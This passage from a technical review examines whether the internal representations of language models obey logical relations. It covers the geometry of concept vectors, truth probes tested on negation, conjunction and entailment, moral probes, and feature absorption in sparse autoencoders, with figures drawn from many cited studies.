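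Golechha and colleagues also expected joy words to have negative scores on the "sadness" axis, since joy and sadness are opposites, but the scores were spread around zero. Park replied that their plot didn't include an estimated vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the typical size of the cosine between random directions. A positive value fits the theory, because joy and sadness are both emotions and their vectors should share an emotion component. It also means researchers can't expect the vectors for opposite concepts to point in opposite directions.

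### The same geometry from word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain the surviving right angles without assuming that the model represents inclusion. They start from word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it. Its vectors depend on how strongly words i and j are associated:

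M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

P(i, j) is the probability that the two words appear close together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. M is positive if they appear together more often than chance. Nava and Wyart found that, on average, M falls steadily with the number of steps d between two words in WordNet. For an example about organisms, they fitted the formula

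M = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 d)

If association depends only on distance in this way, the main directions of variation among the word vectors provably divide the tree from coarse to fine. One direction separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The pattern appeared in both word2vec and Gemma-2B's token vectors, in 15-word trees sampled from many parts of WordNet, and it was much clearer than with shuffled labels.

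They then built vectors from the fitted formula alone and ran the right-angle test on separate 70% samples. The cosines clustered near 0, as they did for Gemma-2B, and shuffling the parents gave very different values. So vectors built from word statistics can pass the right-angle test, even though shuffled vectors fail it.

Those statistics do not capture logical relations. A bird is an organism and is not a fish, but "bird" is two steps from both "organism" and "fish", so the formula gives both pairs an association of 0.17. "Bird" and "animal" are one step apart and get 0.57 in either order, although being a bird implies being an animal and not the reverse.

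The direction of inclusion in the right-angle test comes from the researcher's word lists. Suppose the list for "bird" contains only "bird", and the list for "animal" contains "animal", "bird" and "fish". With the formula above and plain averages in place of discriminant analysis, the test gives −0.04 when "animal" is the parent and −0.72 when "bird" is. The underlying associations are the same in both directions. The results differ because "bird" is on the list for "animal" but "animal" isn't on the list for "bird".

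Nava and Wyart derive their predictions for word2vec, and no similar derivation exists yet for the training of transformers. Their result means that the right angles are not evidence that language models have a mechanism for inclusion, though such a mechanism could still exist.

### Inside the model

Park and colleagues' method applies only to the final layer, whereas most probes read activations from earlier layers. Gangloff applied their estimator to mathematical concepts, using whole texts instead of single words to represent them, and didn't find the predicted right angles.

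Another method can still detect inclusion in the middle layers. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, use prompts such as "Tokyo is part of" to estimate a linear map from the activation for "Tokyo" at one layer to the activation for "Japan" at a later one. They run the map backwards to get a vector for "part of Japan", which they compare with the activations for other places. The five sets of concepts they tested included organisms and people as well as locations, so the results combine is-a and part-whole relations.

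In Llama 3.1 8B, this method found the correct parent 75% of the time, compared with 40% for a simple average of the children's activations. Across four models, shuffling the parent labels reduced accuracy from 74–84% to less than 2%. The readings weren't always consistent with the hierarchy, though. The method correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans but put them with the fish at the next level up.

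Sakata and colleagues had to run the models on examples and use known parent-child pairs, so their method doesn't read inclusion from angles alone. The models also didn't always use the relations that the method could read. In Qwen3 14B, the method identified parent concepts well, but changing the corresponding part of the activation often had little effect on the model's predictions.

### Angles between moral probes

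Reblitz-Richardson compared angles between the weight vectors of six separately trained moral probes, for care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. At layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, every pair had a positive cosine, between 0.19 and 0.33. The average depended heavily on how the researcher built the probes:

| Set of six probes | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Moral concepts, each with its own matched neutral sentences | 0.26 |
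| Non-moral concepts, each with its own matched neutral sentences | 0.013 |
| Non-moral concepts, all with the same neutral sentences | 0.53 |

The non-moral concepts included grammatical tense, sentiment and topic. Their probes were just as easy to train, so the low cosine in the second row doesn't come from weak probes. This low cosine suggests that the moral probes share something beyond the contrast between marked and neutral text. The comparison could have been misleading without matched sentences, as the third row shows. There, unrelated concepts looked twice as similar as the moral ones because all six probes learned to separate their concepts from the same neutral text.

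The shared component also depended on training. Before training, the average cosine was 0.06 across the middle and later layers. It rose to 0.34 after 5,000 steps and fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson hasn't ruled out that the component reflects emotional language in general, because the control concepts didn't include a matched set for emotion. All the models came from the OLMo family.

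The study's other tests could reveal little about structure. The six directions spanned five dimensions, but that is the maximum for this calculation, and random directions also reach it. Moral foundations theory puts care, fairness and liberty in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another. The test of this grouping couldn't produce a p-value below 0.10, because there are only ten ways to split six concepts into two groups of three. In OLMo-2 1B, the p-values were between 0.40 and 0.80. Care and sanctity, which belong to different groups, clustered together at 10 of the 16 layers.

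Another experiment gives a reason to distrust small differences in angle. Reblitz-Richardson computed new vectors for the six concepts in OLMo-2 7B from 30 published moral vignettes. Each concept's new vector had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with its original vector, while the original vectors for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.41 with each other at a nearby layer. Some of the mismatch between new and original vectors must be noise, since there were only five vignettes per concept. Even so, the choice of texts seems to have affected the vectors more than the choice of moral concept did.

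These concepts can be used to test nearness, but not logical relations. A sentence can involve both care and loyalty, and neither implies the other, so no cosine between their vectors would have violated a logical rule.

### What an angle can settle

The angles between linear probes' weight vectors can't replace tests on examples. A probe fires when an activation lies on one side of a flat boundary, and its weight vector is at right angles to that boundary. Unless two boundaries are parallel, they cross and divide the space into four regions, one for each combination of readings. Some possible activations therefore make the "dog" probe fire without the "animal" probe, and others make "dog" and "cat" fire together. Exact implication requires two weight vectors that point in the same direction, with suitable cutoffs, and exact exclusion requires two that point in opposite directions. Three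 weight vectors can't all point in opposite directions from one another, so no choice of weights could guarantee exclusion among "dog", "cat" and "horse".

Two probes at an angle between these extremes can still obey a rule on every real input, if the model's activations never fall in the region that would break it. Checking this requires the activations themselves. If activations were spread evenly in all directions and each probe fired half the time, a cosine of 0.26 would mean that the second probe fired on 58% of the inputs where the first did. The rate expected by chance is 50%, while implication requires 100% and exclusion requires 0%.

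The angles between concept vectors can show nearness, provided that the comparison includes concepts with the same kind of baseline text, but they can't show exclusion, even if Park and colleagues' theory holds exactly. In the three-dimensional example, exclusion shows up only in the scores that words get on each vector. The word "dog" scores 5 on the "dog" vector and 0 on the "cat" vector.

A test might detect inclusion in the final layer if it used lengths as well as angles and its word lists didn't predetermine the result. To prevent that, a researcher could leave all the child's words off the parent's list. In Park and colleagues' theory, any good sample of animal words gives the same "animal" vector, so the cosine should stay at 0. In the small co-occurrence example, removing "bird" from the "animal" list changes the cosine from −0.04 to −0.51.

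## Do truth probes respect negation, conjunction and entailment?

A truth probe scores whole sentences, and words such as "not", "and" and "or" make new sentences out of old ones, so a tester can check the probe's scores against many logical rules.

A probe can do well on such sentences in one sense and badly in another. Suppose it gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France", 0.6 to "Rome is in Italy" and 0.95 to the two joined by "and". All three sentences are true and all three readings are above 0.5, so the probe classifies them correctly. But its credences don't fit together. For any statements A and B,

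max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

so the credence in the conjunction has to be between 0.5 and 0.6. Readings of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 for the same sentences would be coherent, and wrong every time. Experiments on compound sentences often measure only the classification.

### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2023, negation was the first of these tests to cause trouble. For *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann trained truth probes on LLaMA 30B with labelled statements about animals, cities, chemical elements and other subjects. The probes were small neural networks, following a design by Azaria and Mitchell. Levinstein and Herrmann left one subject out of the training data and tested the probes on it, first with ordinary statements and then with negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In a second round, they added the ordinary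 statements about the test subject and some labelled negations about another subject to the training data. The table shows the accuracy at the fourth-last layer:

| Test subject | Ordinary statements | Negations | Negations, after the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Companies | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would be right about a negation exactly when it was wrong about the original statement, which for scientific facts is about 18% of the time. The actual score, 37.3%, is between these two. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences.

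### "True" or "true exclusive-or negated"

One candidate for that other feature is an exclusive-or, which is present when exactly one of two things holds:

| Sentence | True? | Contains "not"? | Exactly one of the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | no | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes | yes |

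The last column matches truth in the first two rows and is the opposite of truth in the other two. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" therefore cannot tell the two features apart. The exclusive-or also has a natural meaning, which is whether the sentence would be true with "not" removed. A model probably has to compute this before it can apply the "not", so it would not be surprising to find it in the activations.

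Most probes will learn a mixture of the two. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives a simple way to separate them, using each fact in the four forms above:

t_A = μ(true, without "not") − μ(false, without "not")

t_N = μ(true, with "not") − μ(false, with "not")

Here μ is the mean activation on sentences of each kind. Half the sum of t_A and t_N is a general truth direction, t_G. Half their difference is a polarity-dependent direction, t_P, which separates true from false one way in ordinary sentences and the other way in negated ones. If a researcher uses t_A itself as the probe's weights, the average gap between its scores for true and false negations is

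t_A · t_N = (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

So the probe works on negations if the general direction is longer than the polarity-dependent one. If it is shorter, the probe labels true negations as false and false ones as true. If the two are equally long, the probe can't separate true negations from false ones on average.

All three cases seem to occur within a single model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements about which country a city is in. From layer 4 on, the probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly. But on negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, meaning they scored the false statement higher in nearly every true-false pair. The middle-layer probes handled negations well.

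The two directions changed in step with this. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12 they accounted for about 33% each, and after that the general direction accounted for more. Bürger and colleagues had earlier looked only at layer 12 and described truth as two-dimensional, which Poulis and colleagues regard as one point in a transition. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) also found the exclusive-or in Llama-2, where truth, the truth of the sentence without "not", and the presence of "not" each had their own direction, at right angles to the other two.

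A reversed reading at layer 7 is therefore poor evidence that the model has contradictory beliefs, because the probe may be accurately reading an intermediate result. Depth can't easily explain the 2023 failures, though, since those probes read layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model. Either LLaMA 30B never separated truth from polarity, or the probes' training data did too little to favor the general direction.

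### Why probes generalise at all

Linear probes can even recover exclusive-ors that seem useless. When half the sentences in a set begin with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:", a probe on LLaMA-2-13B can detect with almost perfect accuracy whether a sentence contains exactly one of "Alice" and "not".

That is puzzling, because a truth probe trained only on "Alice" sentences works well on "Bob" sentences. Within the "Alice" sentences, "true" and "true exclusive-or Alice" carry the same information, since one is the reverse of the other. If both are equally strong in the activations, the probe will rely on them equally. On "Bob" sentences their contributions will then cancel, leaving the probe no better than chance. The same reasoning applies to anything else that stays constant in the training data, such as topic or style, which suggests that truth probes should hardly ever work on new kinds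 of text.

The most likely answer is that most exclusive-ors are weak. Suppose the truth feature separates true from false sentences by a distance of 1, and its exclusive-or with "Alice" separates them by 0.5. By the formula above, a mean-difference probe trained on "Alice" sentences scores the true ones 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 higher than the false ones on average. On "Bob" sentences the average difference shrinks to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, but it still favors the true ones. Negation would then be the exception because that exclusive-or is useful to the model and therefore strong.

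It is less clear why the useless ones exist. Chance alone, in a space with many dimensions, doesn't seem to explain them. After LLaMA-2-13B's weights were shuffled, a probe for "exactly one of Alice and not" scored no higher than 75%, which it can reach by detecting whether either word is present. Another possible explanation is interference, in which the model represents "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is also present, and the probe detects the difference.

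### Larger models and other connectives

Negation causes less trouble in more capable models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and animals, and tested them on the negations. They counted a topic as a success if the AUC was above 0.5:

| Model | Successful topics |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with or without chat training | 0 of 6 |
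| Llama-2-13B, with or without chat training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with or without instruction training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

This is a low bar. An AUC of 0.55 would count as a success, though it would only show that the probe wasn't reversed.

Bao and colleagues used four kinds of probe, from a simple difference of means to a small neural network. The four gave nearly the same results in all but the weakest models, which they take as evidence that the inconsistency is in the models and not in the probes. That inference is weak because all four probes were trained on the same sentences without "not", which could not distinguish truth from the exclusive-or. Bao and colleagues also probed each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was layer 13, next to the layer where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally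 strong. For the 70-billion-parameter models it was layer 33 of 80, a similar relative depth, so larger models may simply finish separating truth from polarity earlier.

The probes worked only on a trained model. On statements about animals, their AUC was 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights and between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights.

Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements, including negated ones, and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". All the probes scored above 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B. They did better with "and" than with "or" on three topics, possibly because "or" is harder for the model. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes trained on single statements about cities worked well on conjunctions at layer 25.

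It's tempting to conclude that these models compute "and" and "or". But a high AUC doesn't require it. Imagine a model that ignores the connective and just averages the truth of the two parts:

| First part, second part | Average | Joined by "and" | Joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 1 | true | true |
| true, false | 0.5 | false | true |
| false, true | 0.5 | false | true |
| false, false | 0 | false | false |

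Averaging the truth values of the two parts, with true as 1 and false as 0, gives every true conjunction a score of 1 and every false one 0.5 or less, so the AUC is 1. The AUC is also 1 for disjunctions, because true ones score at least 0.5 and false ones score 0. Even a model that ignored the first part would reach 0.83 on both, if the four combinations were equally common. A better test would mix "and" sentences with "or" sentences made from the same parts and apply one cutoff to all of them. Averaging fails that test because it gives "true and false" and "true or false" the same score, although only the second is true.

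Poulis and colleagues use a test that is harder to pass by averaging. The sentence "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five, depends on five simple facts, but having more German cities in the list doesn't make it more likely to be true. Probes trained on single facts did much worse on these sentences. Training on lists of two cities didn't help, giving an AUC of 0.57, compared with 0.82 for probes trained on the five-city sentences. The problem first appeared with lists of three cities. All the models tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so longer lists may be less of a problem in larger models.

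None of these experiments compared the probe's credence in a compound sentence with its credences in the parts.

### Whether a premise moves the conclusion

Testers can use entailment to check that kind of fit by adding a premise and seeing how the credence in a conclusion changes. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, did this with Llama-2 and OLMo models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Some of their examples were descriptions of pictures that the model couldn't see, such as four children playing in water, which entails that the children are wet. Others were school science questions, with premises such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there. The prompts called each premise "correct" or "incorrect", so the researchers could affirm or deny it by changing one word.

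Their basic measure is the premise effect:

PE = p(h after q) − p(h)

where p(h) is the reading for the hypothesis alone and p(h after q) is the reading once the prompt has affirmed the premise q. They then replaced the premise with something that shouldn't matter, either random characters or an unrelated premise, and divided the resulting change by PE:

error = |p(h after irrelevant text) − p(h)| / |PE|

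A score of 0 is ideal. A score of 1 means irrelevant text moved the reading as far as the real premise did. The table gives results for logistic-regression probes on Llama-2-7B, each at its most accurate layer. The three readings are averages for hypotheses that the premise supports.

| Data | Premises in probe's training | Accuracy | No premise | Premise affirmed | Premise denied | Error, random characters | Error, unrelated premise |
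|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | no | 93% | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Science | yes | 96% | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Pictures | no | 84% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Pictures | yes | 94% | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The first row shows that a probe can classify well but fit poorly. That probe was right 93% of the time, but a string of gibberish changed its reading about as much as a relevant premise did. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved the error, so much of the error came from the probe, but the remaining error is still large.

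Denied premises are harder to score because a model could reasonably follow either of two policies. If it treats the text as true, denying a supporting premise shouldn't raise the reading for the hypothesis. If it relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true, the reading should be the same whether the text affirms or denies the premise. Schouten and colleagues score violations of both policies. With the averages in the first row, the reading rises from 0.50 to 0.59 after a denial, which violates the first policy by 0.09 / 0.28 = 0.32 of the premise effect. It is still 0.19 below the reading after an affirmation, which violates the second policy by 0.68 of the premise effect. The two scores always add up to at least 1 because no model can follow both policies.

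On the science questions the probes mostly followed the text. On the pictures they hardly reacted to a denial, and in the third row denying the premise raised the reading more than affirming it did, which neither policy allows. A model can't have its own knowledge of a picture it hasn't seen, so the small reaction in the fourth row looks like an error too. But these errors may come from the probe, because it was trained only on affirmed premises and never on telling them apart from denied ones, just as the early truth probes weren't trained on statements containing "not".

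Schouten and colleagues also ran a causal experiment on Llama-2-13B. They shifted the activations of an affirmed premise towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 without changing the text, then read the hypothesis with the same probe. Readings fell for hypotheses that the premise supported, by about 10 percentage points at most, and rose for those it contradicted. If the shift had simply carried over from the premise to the hypothesis, both should have fallen. So the model seems to use this direction when inferring one sentence's truth from another's, though the modest effect suggests that it also uses other information.

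*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) tested a more specific mechanism in two models. To recognize that "John visited Rome" contradicts "John did not visit Rome", a model has to detect that the event is the same and that exactly one sentence negates it, which is an exclusive-or. The researchers found a part of the activations for each condition, and changing both parts together produced the predicted judgments more reliably than changing either alone. The models therefore do use this exclusive-or. The account doesn't cover every kind of negation. It would treat "No one visited Rome" and "John visited Rome" as unrelated because their contents differ, although the first rules out the second.

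### Do the credences fit together?

Dies and colleagues measured fit most directly and found small distances from coherence. In their logic, "Given x, P" is neither true nor false if x is false, and otherwise has the same truth value as P. A coherent probe that gives x a 20% chance of being false must therefore give "Given x, P" at least a 20% chance of being neither. It also can't give "Given x, P" a higher chance of being true than P. At most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all such rules exactly in any model or subject, which is unsurprising because the readings are noisy. The typical correction needed for coherence was smallest for the locations of cities and largest for definitions of words, followed closely by the uses of medicines.

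These figures may overstate how coherent the models are. Dies and colleagues trained the probe for conditionals on labels that came from the same logic, so it had learned some of the rules that the test checked. Departures from coherence were larger with a simple mean-difference probe.

For negation, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, check the fit among four readings. They pair a harmless statement with a harmful one, often its negation, and add "Yes" or "No" to each. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) then supplies a reading for each of the four texts. Accepting one statement should go with rejecting the other, so the reading for "harmless, Yes" should match the one for "harmful, No". Their contradiction index is

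CI = p(harmless, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(harmless, No) × p(harmful, No)

If the readings are 0.92 and 0.11 with "Yes" and 0.08 and 0.89 with "No", the index is 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89 = 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.17. Four readings of 0.5 are coherent but give an index of 0.5, because the index treats uncertainty as partial contradiction, much as weighted model counting does. A second score, polar consistency, measures how far apart the readings that should match are, and is negative if "Yes" and "No" favour opposite statements.

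Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt", so that the paired statements no longer contradicted each other. In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.322 and polar consistency by 0.274. Moving from strict negations to a set that included looser opposites changed them by only 0.073 and 0.030. The scores therefore depend on the word "not", but so would those of a probe that detected only whether a text had exactly one of "not" and "No". Such a probe would score perfectly on both measures for any pair of negations, and would fail when "ttt" replaced "not". Sadiekh and colleagues left out models that were poor at distinguishing harmless statements from harmful ones, which rules out a probe that relies only on this shortcut, but not one that relies on it partly.

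In *Probing LLMs for logical reasoning*, Manigrasso, Schouten and colleagues (2024) combined several small probes using fuzzy logic. They trained these "Logic Tensor Probes" on simple facts, such as Gordon being a German shepherd, and tested them on conjunctions, such as Gordon being a German shepherd and a carnivore. On a scale from 0 to 1, the conjunctions scored 0.65 with BERT and 0.74 with OpenLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0. This is a good sign that the activations contain the simple facts, but it can't show that the model's credence in a conjunction fits its credence in those facts, because the fuzzy formula calculates the conjunction's score from the scores for the facts.

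Another of their experiments does compare separate readings. It uses FrameNet, a database that sorts sentences by the situations they describe, and rules such as "a hostile encounter involves emotions". OpenLLaMA's readings satisfied the rules to a degree of 0.96, but probes trained on random numbers scored 0.94, because the training labels already followed the rules and an implication is easy to satisfy by chance. The readings for the stated situation and the implied one were also best at the same layers, which gives no sign that the model derives one from the other.

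In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief. They trained linear probes on activations and on the outputs of single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In large models, the probes were accurate, and steering along their directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on varied data also worked across subjects. They found only moderate coherence, which they measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes on other data sets.

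That result makes it harder to attribute incoherent readings to a probe finding only a correlate of truth that the model ignores. If steering along a direction changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, the model probably uses that direction. The direction could still mix truth with something else, such as polarity, and a probe can read even the right direction with some error. We would expect moderate coherence both from a coherent model with a slightly misaligned probe and from a model whose beliefs are somewhat inconsistent.

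## Do features for general and specific concepts fire together?

Sparse autoencoders learn without labels, so no labels teach them the logical relations being tested. If one feature fires on dogs and another on animals in general, nothing in the training requires the second to fire whenever the first does. The second often doesn't fire, and the pressure to keep most features inactive is enough to explain this.

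### Why the general feature goes silent

In a common design, training minimises

loss = reconstruction error + λ × (sum of all feature activations)

where λ sets the price of activity. Suppose a model represents every animal with a direction of length 1, and adds a second direction of length 1, at right angles to the first, if the animal is a dog. The obvious dictionary has one feature for each direction, and both fire on dogs. But the "dog" feature could also point halfway between the two directions. A dog's activation is their sum, which has length √2, so this one feature can rebuild it with an activation of about 1.41. The "animal" feature then has nothing left to add.

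| Input | Share of inputs | Penalty with separate features | Penalty with a merged "dog" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5% | 2λ | 1.41λ |
| Other animal | 20% | λ | λ |
| No animal | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30λ | 0.27λ |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activations equally well, but the second has a sparsity penalty about 10% lower. Its "animal" feature fires on every animal except dogs, so the violation rate for "dog" is 100%. Top-K autoencoders have no sparsity penalty and instead allow a fixed number of features to be active, so the merged feature leaves room for another feature.

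Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *A is for Absorption*. They trained an autoencoder on artificial activations made from four directions, the first two of which fired at the rates in the table. The autoencoder found all four directions when they appeared independently, but it learned the merged feature when the second appeared only together with the first.

They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Their test used the first letters of words. "Short" starts with S, so when a feature for "short" fires, a feature for "starts with S" should fire too. In an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the "starts with S" feature fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature had a cosine of 0.12 with a linear probe for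 "starts with S", about a fifth of the "starts with S" feature's cosine. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the probe's direction.

Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter far more than switching off any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of the feature's direction that matched the probe, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using that part of the direction to represent the fact that "short" starts with S.

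### Why absorption is stable

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition that any two features must meet if no small change is to lower the loss. Let θ be the angle between their directions. On the inputs where one feature is silent, −cos θ has to lie between the smallest and largest values of

z / m − 1

where z is the other feature's activation and m is its average over all inputs. The expression is −1 whenever that other feature is silent.

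If "animal" and "dog" have separate features, "dog" is silent whenever "animal" is, so the expression for "dog" is always −1 on those inputs. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the pair is unstable unless both features point in the same direction. After absorption, "animal" is also silent on dogs. On inputs where "animal" is silent, the expression for "dog" now runs from −1 to 1/0.05 − 1 = 19 at the rates in the table, so the condition allows any angle. On inputs where "dog" is silent, the expression for "animal" runs from −1 to 1/0.2 − 1 = 4, so the condition holds there as well.

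Absorption has therefore turned a hierarchy into two mutually exclusive categories, "dog" and "animal other than a dog". A tester who took the features' names at face value would conclude that being a dog rules out being an animal.

Dorrell checked the condition on an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an early language model, and found no violations in about 14 million pairs of features. Because the condition depends on the extremes of the range, a single input on which "dog" fires at normal strength without "animal" is enough to satisfy it. The result therefore gives only limited support for widespread absorption. It rules out perfect implication between features but allows them to fire together nearly all the time.

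Dorrell did find violations of the condition when running the same autoencoder on text unlike its training data. On French Wikipedia, a feature for French loan words fired so widely that it was active whenever a certain grammatical feature was. Unfamiliar data can therefore produce perfect implication between two features whose concepts have no is-a relation.

### When one feature stands for the whole family

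In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "absorption" for the opposite outcome, in which the general feature fires and the specific ones disappear. They consider an activation that contains k members of one family, such as several kinds of fruit. Each member contributes a shared "fruit" direction of length 1 and its own direction of length α. Each active feature adds a penalty of λ, however strongly it fires.

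Using k specific features rebuilds the activation exactly and costs λk. Using only the shared feature costs λ, plus an error of α²k for the members' own directions. The shared feature is cheaper when

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

If α² is 0.25, this boundary is at 0.5 for two fruits and 0.375 for three. For a single fruit there is no boundary, because the specific feature always gives the lower loss. Below the boundary, "apple" and "pear" fire without "fruit", which breaks the implication. Above it, "fruit" fires alone, which breaks no rule but doesn't show which fruits are present. The ideal result for a logical test is that "fruit" fires along with a feature for each member. That takes k + 1 features, so its loss is always higher than that of the k specific features alone. Combining "fruit" with features for only some of the members never gives the lowest loss either.

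On artificial data, the observed switch came within about 5% of the predicted boundary across 30 combinations of family size and α². But this check compared the same two strategies as the prediction did, so it mainly confirms the arithmetic. Trained Top-K autoencoders are a better test, and they switched within one step of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

Results from a real language model, Pythia-160m, are mixed. The researchers preregistered a prediction for 50 families of WordNet concepts. The lower a family's predicted boundary, the more often a single feature should be strongest for all its members. They predicted a rank correlation of −0.6 or below but found +0.41. They traced much of the discrepancy to family size, since one feature is more likely to be strongest for every member by chance when the family is small.

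They then developed another measure, which compares how closely the autoencoder's directions match the family's shared direction and its members' directions. The correlations were −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. With the method fixed, new families gave −0.61 and −0.91, and randomly assembled families didn't reproduce the result. The result therefore replicated, but they chose this measure after the first one had failed, and they computed the shared direction differently at each layer. The correlations also hold family size constant, so the only part of the predicted boundary that still varies is α², or how much the members differ. A simpler explanation would be that families of similar concepts are more likely to share a direction. Because the measure compares only directions, it can't show which features fire together.

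### Scoring a hierarchy of features

Firing together is the main subject of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, in which Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues set out seven requirements. The first is that each feature stands for something people can understand. As a stand-in, they measure how similar the images that activate it are to one another. By the same measure, a child should be more specific than its parent. A parent's children should also resemble each other. The other four requirements concern activations on particular inputs, written a(p) for the parent and a(c) for the child:

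| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Implication: an active child comes with an active parent | P(a(p) > 0, given a(c) > 0) |
| Dominance: the parent is at least as active as the child | P(a(p) ≥ a(c), given that both are active) |
| Refinement: an active parent often comes with an active child | P(some child is active, given a(p) > 0) |
| Correlation: parent and children grow stronger together | rank correlation of a(p) with the largest a(c), on inputs where some child is active |

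The correlation score can reveal a problem that the implication score misses. Suppose three photographs of dogs give "animal" activations of 3, 2 and 1, and "dog" activations of 1, 2 and 3. Implication is perfect, and dominance holds in two of the three cases. But the correlation is −1, because "animal" weakens as "dog" gets stronger. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. The better-known hard absorption is the extreme case, in which the parent feature does not activate at all.

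They compared six autoencoders with about 6,000 features each:

- a standard Top-K design;
- EWG-SAE, which penalises activity more in some groups of features than in others;
- two "Matryoshka" designs, which must also rebuild the input under a series of different limits, either on the size of the dictionary (ArchMSAE) or on the number of active features (ActMSAE);
- MP-SAE, which adds features one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over;
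- H-SAE, which has a built-in hierarchy of 361 parents with 16 children each.

The activations came from three image encoders: CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, and the language model Gemma-4 E2B. Except in H-SAE, the researchers had to work out the hierarchy themselves. They used 500,000 images to link features and another 500,000 to score the links. A feature counted as a parent if it was active for at least 90% of the child's activity, weighted by strength. High implication scores are therefore built in, and the other scores are more informative. The table shows the hierarchies for CLIP, averaged over three training runs:

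| Autoencoder | Features in the hierarchy | Parents | Features on the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| ArchMSAE | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| ActMSAE | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

Top-K's child features were more specific than their parents and resembled each other, so the hierarchy made sense, but dominance, refinement and correlation were all low. EWG-SAE did no better. ArchMSAE's features fired together more consistently, but its children were hardly more specific than their parents. ActMSAE had the best overall results, with high refinement and a deeper hierarchy. Some of these results may come from near-duplicate features, since about 1,700 overlapped heavily with a sibling. H-SAE's parents and children fired together by design, but the children were usually less specific than their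 parents, and many had no recognisable meaning.

MP-SAE had no pairs that met the 90% standard. When Grandien and colleagues linked its features with a looser similarity measure, the parent was active only 12% of the times the child fired.

Soft absorption affected every design with a hierarchy. The average correlation was above zero, but each autoencoder had many families with a negative correlation. Correlation seems a better sign of soft absorption than dominance, because dominance compares the raw activations of two features that have no common scale.

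Some of the links also aren't is-a relations. One CLIP hierarchy put swimming pools and billiard tables under "pool", presumably because their captions share the word. Another put eggs under chickens. An egg can be easy to recognise even when it isn't clear what laid it, so a strong "egg" feature with a weak "chicken" feature may be reasonable.

### Building the rule into the readout

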